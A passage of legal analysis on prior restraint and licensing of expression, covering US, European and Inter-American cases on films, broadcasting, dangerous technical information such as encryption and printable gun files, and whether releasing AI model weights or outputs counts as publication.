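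A government's power to prohibit something doesn't automatically include the power to license it at an official's discretion. The dissenters in *Lakewood* argued that a city that could ban newspaper vending boxes entirely could also take the milder step of licensing them. The majority replied that a ban treats every newspaper alike, whereas a discretionary licence lets the mayor choose among them. The Court had made the same distinction forty years earlier, when it let one city ban noisy loudspeaker trucks but did not let another have its police chief decide who could use loudspeakers.

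*Lakewood* applies only to licences closely connected with expression. Brennan wrote that it does not cover building permits, even though a hostile official might occasionally use one to obstruct a newspaper's new printing plant. A court could compare the newspaper's treatment with the handling of permits for other buildings.

Many licences fall somewhere between a film permit and a building permit. The ordinance in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990) required sexually oriented businesses, such as adult bookshops and cinemas, to hold a licence. The city had to inspect the premises first but faced no effective deadline, so it could delay a licence indefinitely. Six justices voted against the scheme, but *Procedural Safeguards Against Censorship*, a law review note on the case, records that they could not agree on the reasons. Justice O'Connor and two colleagues required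 a deadline for the decision and prompt access to a court, but did not require the city to start the lawsuit and prove its case. They reasoned that Dallas was not judging particular films or books, and that a business that cannot open without a licence will usually go to court itself. The other three would have kept all the safeguards.

Lower courts have generally applied O'Connor's less strict version of the *Freedman* safeguards to business licences. In the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s, however, federal judges applied the stricter *Freedman* version to export licences for encryption software.

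The Supreme Court relaxed the rules further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than fifty people, and campaigners for legal marijuana had received some permits and been refused others. A unanimous Court held that *Freedman* did not apply because the permit rule was content-neutral, covering football matches as well as rallies. A content-neutral rule applies regardless of what anyone says, and American courts review it less strictly than a rule that depends on what is said. The justices said that even a neutral permit for speech in a public place needs standards definite enough for a court to check. The park district had a list of thirteen grounds for refusal, had at most 28 days to decide and had to give its reasons in writing.

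| Licence | Clear standards | Deadline for the official | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to show a particular film (*Freedman*) | Required | Short and fixed by law | The censor must sue and prove the case, and the court must decide promptly |
| Licence for a business that sells expression (*FW/PBS*, O'Connor's version) | Required | Reasonable and fixed by law | The applicant must sue, and the court must be able to act promptly |
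| Content-neutral permit to use a park (*Thomas*) | Required | The *Freedman* deadline does not apply | The applicant must sue, and the standards must allow effective review |

Much of the case therefore depends on whether the court sees the licence as a neutral safety rule, as the government will argue if it can, or as censorship, as the applicant will argue. A list of grounds for refusal that refer only to crowds, noise or damage supports the government's view, but a history of refusing one side of an argument undermines it. The *Thomas* Court said the campaigners could still sue if they found a pattern of favouritism.

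### Pressure without a licence

An official with no licensing power may still be able to stop a publication by asking. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to encourage morality among the young. The commission sent a wholesale distributor at least 35 notices listing books and magazines it considered unsuitable for people under eighteen. In each notice, it thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The police had copies of the lists, and an officer would visit to ask what he had done about them. He stopped selling the titles and returned unsold copies.

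In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission's warnings to a book distributor were a system of prior restraint. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which the distributor could ignore. The Court looked at how the advice worked in practice and found that people don't lightly ignore a veiled threat of prosecution. Adults had also lost access to books that the commission considered unsuitable only for minors. The informality left publishers worse off because they got no notice, hearing or prompt ruling from a judge.

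*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an official with much stronger powers. Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which licenses insurers. According to the NRA, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would overlook some unrelated breaches if they stopped doing business with gun-rights groups. She also issued letters urging insurers and banks to consider how such business could damage their reputations. The justices held unanimously that, if the NRA's account was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use regulatory power to coerce them into punishing its speech. Judges consider, among other things, the tone of the request, the official's authority over the recipient, whether the recipient took the request as a threat, and whether the official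 mentioned consequences.

Such a case is hard to prove because the company under pressure usually prefers to stay on good terms with its regulator. The insurers did not sue, and the NRA could sue only because it had learned enough to describe a particular meeting. A few weeks after *Vullo*, the Court rejected a suit by social media users who said federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts, because the users could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own rules, had caused the removals. The NRA's victory was also limited. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

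### American radio and the licence that ran out

Early radio stations got none of the protection that Near's newspaper received. The Radio Act of 1927 required broadcasters to renew their licences regularly and let the Federal Radio Commission refuse renewals that would not serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", although the Act also forbade the Commission to censor.

The first important test was about public health. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor famous for transplanting goat glands into men, owned the station KFKB. On the air he read letters from listeners he had never examined, diagnosed them and recommended medicines by number, which pharmacists sold and paid him a share of the proceeds. The Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the station's licence, and in 1931 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision. The judges said the Commission had only considered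 Brinkley's past conduct, on the biblical principle "By their fruits ye shall know them." They ruled that this was not censorship because the Commission had not inspected any programme before he broadcast it.

The next year the same court used similar reasoning in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932). Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, had used his church's station to attack Catholics, Jews, judges and city officials, and a court had convicted him of contempt over some of his remarks. The judges held that refusing to renew the licence was "neither censorship nor previous restraint", since Shuler could still say what he liked but had no right to say it over a public frequency.

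Within two years, the Commission had used its power to refuse renewal first to protect patients and then to take a critic of public officials off the air. Near and Shuler both mixed bigotry with charges of official corruption, and the main difference between them was that Near published in print and Shuler broadcast. The judges in *Trinity Methodist* relied on the shortage of frequencies. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so somebody has to decide who gets it, and the Supreme Court later accepted scarcity as a reason for regulating broadcasters more than newspapers. Scarcity explains why someone must choose between applicants, but not why the Commission should base that choice on a minister's opinions.

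Unlike Shuler, the street preacher Carl Kunz won his case, in 1951. New York City required a yearly permit to speak about religion in the street, and it had revoked Kunz's because he ridiculed other faiths. He preached without one and was arrested and convicted. Warren recounts in his dissent in *Times Film* that the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the city had given an official discretionary power to control religious speech in advance. Kunz's permit and Shuler's licence were both lost over past speech, but nobody argued that places to preach in New York were scarce, as radio frequencies are.

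### Two films about Christ

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets states require "the licensing of broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". It also permits restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, such as protecting morals or the rights of others. The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds many Latin American states, is much stricter about prior restraint. Under its Article 13, expression "shall not be subject to prior censorship", and a state may only hold people liable afterwards. The one exception lets a state control access to public entertainments to protect children.

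In *Wingrove v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by seven votes to two, the British board's refusal to classify *Visions of Ecstasy*, an eighteen-minute video with erotic scenes of St Teresa and the crucified Christ. The judges said that prior restraints called for special scrutiny but that the Convention did not rule them out. They gave Britain considerable latitude because European countries had no common view of what offends religious believers. Nigel Wingrove, the director, had argued that a restricted category would have been enough. The Court answered that once a video is on the market, people can copy, lend and sell it beyond the authorities' control. A regulator could make the same argument more strongly about model weights. Parliament abolished the offence of blasphemy in 2008, and the board passed the video uncut for adults in 2012.

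In *Olmedo Bustos v. Chile* (2001), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Chile's ban on Martin Scorsese's *The Last Temptation of Christ* was prior censorship. Chile's film council had banned the film in 1988, then approved it for adults in 1996. A group of citizens sued in the name of Christ and the Catholic Church, among others, and Chilean courts restored the ban. The Inter-American Court did not consider how offensive the film was or whether the ban was proportionate. The exception for children did not apply because the viewers were adults, and it made no difference that courts had imposed the ban after a hearing.

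Under *Freedman*, a judge could stop a film if the censor proved that it was obscene. The American Convention prohibits bans on what adults may watch, even after a careful judicial procedure. Chile removed film censorship from its constitution later in 2001, and cinemas were eventually able to show *The Last Temptation of Christ*.

### Two opposition television channels

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV) had broadcast in Venezuela since 1953 and bitterly opposed President Hugo Chávez. In December 2006, five months before its licence was due to expire, Chávez announced in a speech to the armed forces that there would be no new licence for a channel that supported coups. The government later gave a more neutral reason, that it needed the frequency for a public service channel. Venevisión, another private network, had a licence that expired on the same day. It had softened its criticism of the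 government, which renewed its licence.

In *Granier v. Venezuela* (2015), the Inter-American Court accepted that a broadcaster has no right to automatic licence renewal and that a state may reorganise its frequencies. It still ruled against Venezuela, because it concluded that the official reason for not renewing RCTV's licence was a cover for punishing the channel's editorial line. Officials had threatened RCTV for years and had announced the outcome before completing any proper procedure. The American Convention forbids indirect restrictions on expression and lists the abuse of controls over radio frequencies as an example. The Court ordered Venezuela to return the frequency to RCTV while it held an open process for awarding it. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal declared the judgment unenforceable, and RCTV did not get its channel back.

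NIT, a Moldovan channel, supported the Communist Party, which had gone into opposition in 2009. Moldovan law required broadcasters to give balanced news. The regulator repeatedly found that NIT's bulletins favoured the Communists and attacked the governing parties without giving them a chance to reply. It imposed lesser penalties, including fines and a temporary suspension, then revoked the licence in April 2012. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the revocation in *NIT S.R.L. v. Moldova* (2022), with three judges dissenting.

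The majority in *NIT* gave weight to the earlier penalties, which had given the channel several chances to change. The channel could apply for a new licence after a year and publish online in the meantime. The majority also found too little evidence that the regulator had acted to silence criticism of the government. The dissenters thought that taking the main opposition channel off the air was a disproportionate way to encourage a variety of views.

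Moldova's case looks worse than Venezuela's in one respect, because Moldova was enforcing a rule about the content of news, while Venezuela's stated reason for refusing RCTV had nothing to do with content. But Moldova could point to published rules, a record of breaches and a ladder of penalties, whereas Venezuela's president had explained his real reason on television. A test of motive works best when officials reveal their motives. Censorship would have been much harder to prove if Venezuela's government had said less in public and let RCTV's licence expire after a brief technical report.

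### What a court would ask about other licences

Courts give these questions different weight. An American court may strike down a licensing requirement for speech because the statute sets no standards or deadline, even if no one has abused it. The European Court usually weighs the whole history of a case. The Inter-American Court may stop at the second question if officials decide in advance what adults can see.

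1. What does the licence allow someone to do? It may cover a particular work, a business that deals in expression, or an activity like building, where speech is involved only now and then. The closer it is to a particular work, the more safeguards the holder can expect.
2. Would the decision have been different if the work had expressed another opinion? If so, the rule is content-based in practice, whatever the statute calls it. Conditions and delays count as well as refusals.
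3. Could an applicant have predicted the result from criteria that existed beforehand? "Harmless", "sacrilegious" and "necessary and reasonable" give little help. A closed list of grounds gives much more, provided that it also governs the conditions and any later revocation.
4. How long may the official take, and what happens in the meantime? An applicant needs a deadline that covers every inspection or test. The holder of an existing licence needs to know whether the activity can continue until a court has ruled.
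5. Who has to go to court, and who has to prove what? A right of appeal is worth less to someone who will have lost the season, the election or the business before the hearing.
6. What did officials say and do before they decided? Useful evidence includes threats, an outcome announced before the hearing, and a competitor who behaved the same way and kept its licence.
7. Would something milder have worked? An age limit, a fine or a short suspension might have been enough. A court may also ask whether the speaker can still reach the same audience by other means, and whether officials could undo a release that turned out to be harmful.
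8. If there was no formal decision, could the person making the request have punished a refusal? A request from an agency that also issues the company's licences, or can investigate it, may be an order in practice.

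## Can a state require a licence to publish dangerous technical information?

Film censors mostly worried about what a work would do to its audience's morals or opinions. Governments fear that readers will use some technical information to make a weapon, start an epidemic or send messages that no intelligence agency can read. The exception in *Near* for troopship sailing dates did not settle how much other dangerous information a government may suppress in advance. Later disputes concerned a hydrogen bomb article, encryption software, bird flu research and computer files for printing guns.

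In most of these cases the government relied on export controls, which require a licence before anyone sends certain goods or knowledge abroad. Foreigners can read websites and scientific journals, so a rule about exports easily becomes a rule about publishing. The American government also used an export order against a frontier AI model in June 2026.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never seen a government document. Disclosing it is a crime if the person has reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Act has no licensing office for publishers, but it has much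 the same effect, because the safe course is to have officials clear the text before publishing it.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no security clearance, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works by reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing people. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, to show that official secrecy mostly stifled debate. In February 1979 the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's facts. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

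The case went to Robert Warren, a trial judge in Milwaukee. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts that were not in the public realm, and that it could help a "medium size nation" develop a bomb faster at a time when only five countries had one. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Because of this "disparity of risk", he granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

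This is the comparison of errors from drug regulation, with an almost unlimited value for H, the size of the harm. But Warren never estimated how likely the harm was. His finding that it would be "direct, immediate and irreparable" is also hard to reconcile with his own account, in which a foreign government would first have to build a weapons industry.

Judge Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear secrecy. Morland considered them essential to his argument, which was that an outsider could find them. Even though Warren was concerned only with physical danger, he ended up deciding which parts of a political article its readers needed.

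Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have required them to promise secrecy, so they could not attend the closed hearing. Their lawyers could attend but could not tell them what had happened there. The lawsuit also revealed information. A group of government scientists complained that official affidavits had in effect confirmed Morland's design, which readers could otherwise only have guessed was right.

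In the following months a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at the government's Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Warren declined to lift the injunction because he held that a mistake did not put the reports in the public domain. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, describing a design he had deduced from public sources. The government gave up the case, and Morland's article appeared in November. Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* describes the case as one of the few in American history in which a court stopped a newspaper from publishing.

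No appeals court ruled on the injunction, and a trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other judges. The "born secret" rule is still law, but it is uncertain whether the government can constitutionally apply it to information a private citizen has worked out alone.

### Encryption software

Until the late 1990s, the State Department classified strong encryption software as a munition, along with guns and missiles. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and strong encryption would prevent this.

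In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption programs printed in the back. It said he did not. When he asked about a floppy disk containing the same programs, it said the disk was a munition. A computer could run the programs from the disk at once, while someone with the book would have to type them in. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's challenge, holding that even if the programs were speech, the government was regulating what they could do and not the ideas in them.

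Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had more success in a California court. Internet Library's *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of State, et al* explains that he had described an encryption method in both an English-language paper and source code, the human-readable text of a program. He needed a licence to send the source code abroad or show it to a foreigner. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel let his lawsuit against the State Department proceed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1996), a digital rights group, announced that her ruling was the first by an American court to treat source code as speech under the First Amendment.

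That December, Patel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they lacked the procedural safeguards that *Freedman* had required for films. By then the government was moving control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which had its own regulations. Bernstein had to challenge those too. He won again in August 1997, but Patel suspended her order while the government appealed.

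In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher reasoned that the rules made scientists get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion", and lacked adequate safeguards. Her reasoning concerned source code as cryptographers use it, to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, and she did not say that all software is speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages, whatever professors might also learn from reading it.

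Less than five months after the opinion, on 30 September, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it and ordered that a larger panel rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed its rules again so that, from January 2000, anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online after telling the government where to find it. For this kind of software, registration had largely replaced licensing. The appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 she held that he no longer had standing to sue, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

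Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won the ruling that still stands. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website to teach students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The judges left it to a lower court to decide whether the licensing rules were lawful under intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to.

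A government can pass that test more easily than it may sound. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It reasoned that Congress had aimed the ban at what the program made a computer do.

The encryption rules were failing in practice well before the government relaxed them. Volunteers in Europe scanned printed books containing the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the program without breaking American law. American software companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors that needed no licence. That pressure probably did as much as the lawsuits to change the policy.

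### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately found that the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters of the research thought the results would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early. Critics feared that someone would repeat the work to cause a pandemic, or that a laboratory would cause one by accident.

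The US government had funded both projects, but it did not require a licence to publish the results. An advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details, and officials looked for a way to give the full text only to scientists who needed it. Restricted sharing proved difficult, partly because US export controls exempt openly published research but would have applied to the restricted details. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's.

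The Dutch government, however, told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. European Union rules control the export of technology related to certain pathogens, and H5N1 was one of them. Fouchier at first said he would publish without a licence, although he could have been imprisoned for doing so. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June.

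Erasmus continued to contest the requirement, because virologists feared needing official permission for every paper on a listed pathogen. The European rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information already "in the public domain". In September 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither exemption applied. It found that the research had a practical aim and that Fouchier had combined published methods to get a new result. The public-domain exemption can do little for researchers with a new finding, because the finding is not public until they publish it.

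In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that judgment aside without deciding who was right. Erasmus had applied for the licence and received it, so the judges found that it had nothing left to contest. A researcher who wants a ruling may therefore have to publish without applying and risk prosecution, as Ronald Freedman did when he showed his film in Baltimore, or apply and be turned down.

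### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun rights, published files in 2013 for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department told the company to take them down while it decided whether the files needed an export licence. The company complied and sued two years later. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court refused to let it publish while the case continued. The majority reasoned that a delay would harm the company only temporarily, but files posted in the meantime would stay online more or less for ever.

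The government then reversed its position and, in a 2018 settlement, agreed to allow publication and pay some of the company's legal costs. Several states sued to stop this, and on 31 July a judge in Seattle blocked the new policy. The judge later ruled that federal officials had not followed the proper procedure. Responsibility eventually passed to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. By then, the courts had spent years on the export rules without deciding whether the files were protected speech.

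Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how the dispute moved to New Jersey. The state's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018. That November, the legislature made it a crime to provide anyone in the state with digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Under this rule, the recipient needs the licence. The company may send its files to a licensed manufacturer without asking permission, but it has to check who its customers are. It has screened visitors to its website since 2020 and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey.

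On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, unanimously upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) agreed that the First Amendment can cover computer code but held that courts may not assume that it does, because all code is functional. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, is not covered. Otherwise, she reasoned, it would be hard to ban computer viruses, since a virus can also teach a programmer something. Robbing a bank to teach someone how to do it would not make the robbery speech.

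Under this ruling, a court has to consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The company had not said enough about any of this. Krause could not tell, for example, whether the company's "files concerning" the Liberator were instructions for a printer or a history of the pistol. The company had alleged that its files were "mere information stores" that could make nothing without other software and human judgement. The trial judge had invited it to add detail, but it declined, presumably because it wanted the court to rule without further proof that such files are speech.

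Both sides have made the decision sound broader than it is. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), an article by gun-control lawyers, treats it as confirmation that states may regulate these files. Krause rejected an argument that the statute was too vague, but she did not consider whether it was a prior restraint or whether it would be constitutional if the files were expressive. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit denied coverage to computer code, but the court denied it only to one company, which had not described its code well enough.

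The lawyers are right that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. In the Sixth Circuit, a programmer who shares source code has First Amendment protection from the start, and the government must justify restricting it. In the Third Circuit, the programmer must first set out facts showing that the code is expressive. Krause's test thus puts back on the publisher part of the burden of proof that *Freedman* put on the censor. A state in the Third Circuit that required a licence for purely functional code would probably not have to provide the *Freedman* safeguards, which apply only to speech. It is less clear how the test would treat model weights, since Krause acknowledged that even gun files do not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code (the version that machines read).

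The company asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to hear its appeal, as No. 26-184. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September. A single justice can prompt such a request, so at least one apparently wanted to consider the case further. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and by 2 December the Court had not decided whether to take the case, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The petition also asks whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas. The Court could take up that question alone and leave the dispute about code for later.

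Blackman and Flores report that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks of the ruling and refused another publisher of such files temporary relief. The judge did not have to follow the ruling, which binds only federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

### Function as well as expression

Judges in these cases usually asked how much a reader must do before the information causes harm. An article about a bomb is useless without a weapons industry, a virology paper requires a laboratory and skilled staff, and a gun file requires a printer and some patience. Krause drew on earlier cases that distinguished a book about mushrooms from an aeronautical chart. Courts have treated the chart more like a product because a pilot relies on it as on a compass, while a reader considers what the book says.

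However, Warren was the only judge who stopped a publication outright, and that publication was ordinary prose. The possible harm was so great that he paid little attention to how much work a reader would have to do to use the information. Bernstein's software was much easier to use, but it had killed nobody, and Bernstein won his case. A state therefore seems able to defend a licence for technical information by showing either that the information works almost like a machine or that the possible harm is catastrophic. The second argument is more dangerous for free speech, because officials can use it against a book.

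### Why there are so few final rulings

| Dispute | How long the rule held up open publication | How the dispute stopped | What still binds other courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Progressive* | About six months | The government dropped it after another newspaper printed similar material | Nothing |
| Bernstein | Nearly five years from his lawsuit | The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing | Nothing, because the court withdrew its opinion |
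| Junger | Over three years from his lawsuit | The government relaxed the rules | Source code is protected speech in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee |
| Fouchier | Some weeks | The appeal court found nothing left to contest | Nothing |
| Gun files, export rules | About five years on the company's own site | Settlement, then new rules | Nothing on whether the files are speech |
| Gun files, New Jersey | Since 2018, for unlicensed residents | Petition pending | The Third Circuit's test for code |

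A government that expects to lose in court can grant the licence, rewrite the rule or drop the case, and any of these may prevent a ruling against it. The applicant usually gets what they wanted, but the government keeps the power to require a licence from others.

Delay before a final ruling tends to favour the state. A judge who must quickly decide whether to allow publication in that period has a reason to block it, because a court can lift an order later but cannot recall a published file. Warren and the Fifth Circuit both reasoned this way. This is a sensible argument for a short pause, but if the case ends without a final ruling, the publisher gets no decision beyond the temporary order.

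### When the information is already out

A licence can prevent harm only if the people who would misuse the information cannot get it elsewhere. The earlier model of a regulator's errors can include this. Let q be the chance that they would get it anyway. Refusing permission then prevents only (1 − q) of the harm, so the regulator should refuse when

p > D/((1 − q)H + D).

If H = 100 and D = 10, as before, a 90 per cent chance that they would find the information anyway raises the threshold from about 9 per cent to 50 per cent (10/20). If they are certain to find it, refusing permission prevents no harm but still leaves the publisher and its readers worse off.

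Officials and publishers disagree mostly about how easily people could get the information elsewhere. *The Progressive* argued that any diligent reader could find the facts in Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren answered that scattered facts are not the same as a correct account that combines them. Both had a point, since the researcher Chuck Hansen worked out a design from public sources, but it was not as good as Morland's. In the 1990s, programmers could get strong encryption from Europe, so the American export licence mainly inconvenienced people who obeyed the law.

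For gun files, q depends on who is looking for them. Blackman and Flores say that the company's early publications led to millions of downloads, so a determined person can probably find a copy on another site. New Jersey's rule may still do some good by deterring a teenager who would have downloaded pistol files on impulse from the company's website.

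## Is releasing an AI model a kind of publication?

American courts demand the *Freedman* safeguards, such as a short deadline and a burden of proof on the censor, only when a licence restricts expression. If a frontier model is not expression, an agency could take a year over an application and give vague reasons, and the developer would have only the protections of ordinary administrative law. The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. Courts may also reach different conclusions about research papers, training code, weights and outputs, since a rule could restrict any one of these without restricting the others.

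### Research papers and training code

The speaker in a research paper is clearly its author, and few lawyers doubt that the First Amendment covers such papers. Mark and Scher considered a law that would classify AI research as secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. They call an order against publishing a paper a "classic" prior restraint, or direct prohibition, and a licensing system an "administrative" one. To defend a prohibition, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. The destructive power of the hydrogen bomb was already known at the time of the *Progressive* case, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI,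 and that a court might have to rule before anyone did.

Training code is the program that engineers write to turn data into a model, usually in a language such as Python that other engineers can read, and the programmer is the speaker. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects such code, because engineers discuss and refine it much as cryptographers did Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, although a company's private code may get less protection than an academic's. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the weights deserve stronger protection than the code, the reverse of Mark and Scher's ranking. He regards an algorithm as a set of instructions, and courts have given governments some freedom to restrict instructions for evading tax or making illegal drugs.

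### Are weights more like a machine or an anthology?

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights have no speaker. If they had one, it would presumably be the developer, who chose the training data and the goals of training. Rozenshtein was answering a group of civil-society organisations and academics who had warned the US government that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. He points out that programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas, but nobody reads weights. Even a skilled engineer can learn almost nothing from a typical model's billions of weights without running the model or analysing it with other software. People distribute weights mainly for computers to use.

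Rozenshtein argues that the possibility of learning from weights is not enough to make them speech. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein also considers whether weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings, which most people can't read either. He answers that people use weights mainly to run a model and rarely as a description of the world.

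Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a developer might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, although the state could still stop it for an important reason unrelated to the protest. Second, a restriction on weights might interfere with people's right to use a model, just as a ban on a video game would violate players' rights even though they never read its machine code. He thinks the second exception will seldom matter, because most people use models through hosted access and don't need the weights. This is a good defence of licensing the release of weights, but it makes licensing hosted access harder to justify, since refusing hosted access would take the model away from nearly everyone.

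Paradis starts with a language model's training data, an enormous body of human speech that engineers have selected and weighted. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that curating other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do much of the selecting. Paradis thinks the same should hold for a model, since one trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. He rejects the objection that weights don't qualify because they are unreadable, since the music on a CD is also unreadable until a machine decodes it. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

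The CD comparison is the weaker argument, because a CD player reproduces the song that the musician recorded, whereas a model produces sentences that nobody chose. The curation argument is stronger, especially for the later stages of training, when developers decide how a model should discuss abortion or how readily it should contradict a user. But a developer who picked training text to give a model a conservative outlook has a better claim to be expressing something than one whose model learned virology from textbooks that were part of a general body of training text. *Moody* also concerned companies that enforced their own written rules about posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett raised the possibility that a company that leaves such judgements to an AI may not be expressing anything itself.

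### Does a chatbot's answer have a speaker?

An output is whatever the model produces in response to a user, usually text. Its speaker might be the developer, the user, the model itself or nobody. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that outputs have no speaker. The essay was about California's Senate Bill 1047, which covered the largest models and which the governor vetoed later in 2024. The bill would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme hazards, such as help with a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against users exploiting those hazards.

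The essay points out that ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, although OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it. It can also name Paul as the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. A developer builds such a model to be able to say nearly anything, not to convey a message. Salib has made the argument at greater length in a law review article. The three scholars still think there are limits on how states may regulate outputs. They treat a model as a tool for composing expression, and think courts should review most rules about such tools under intermediate scrutiny, the test that *Junger* set for encryption software.

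Mark and Scher distinguish between the model as an entity and as a tool. They doubt that courts will give a model its own speech rights. Corporations have such rights because they are associations of people, which a model is not. But they argue that a person who uses a model to write something is still speaking, even if the wording surprises that person. This argument fits someone who drafts an article with a chatbot and publishes it, but it applies less well to someone who asks the chatbot a question and reads the reply, because that person is mostly a reader.

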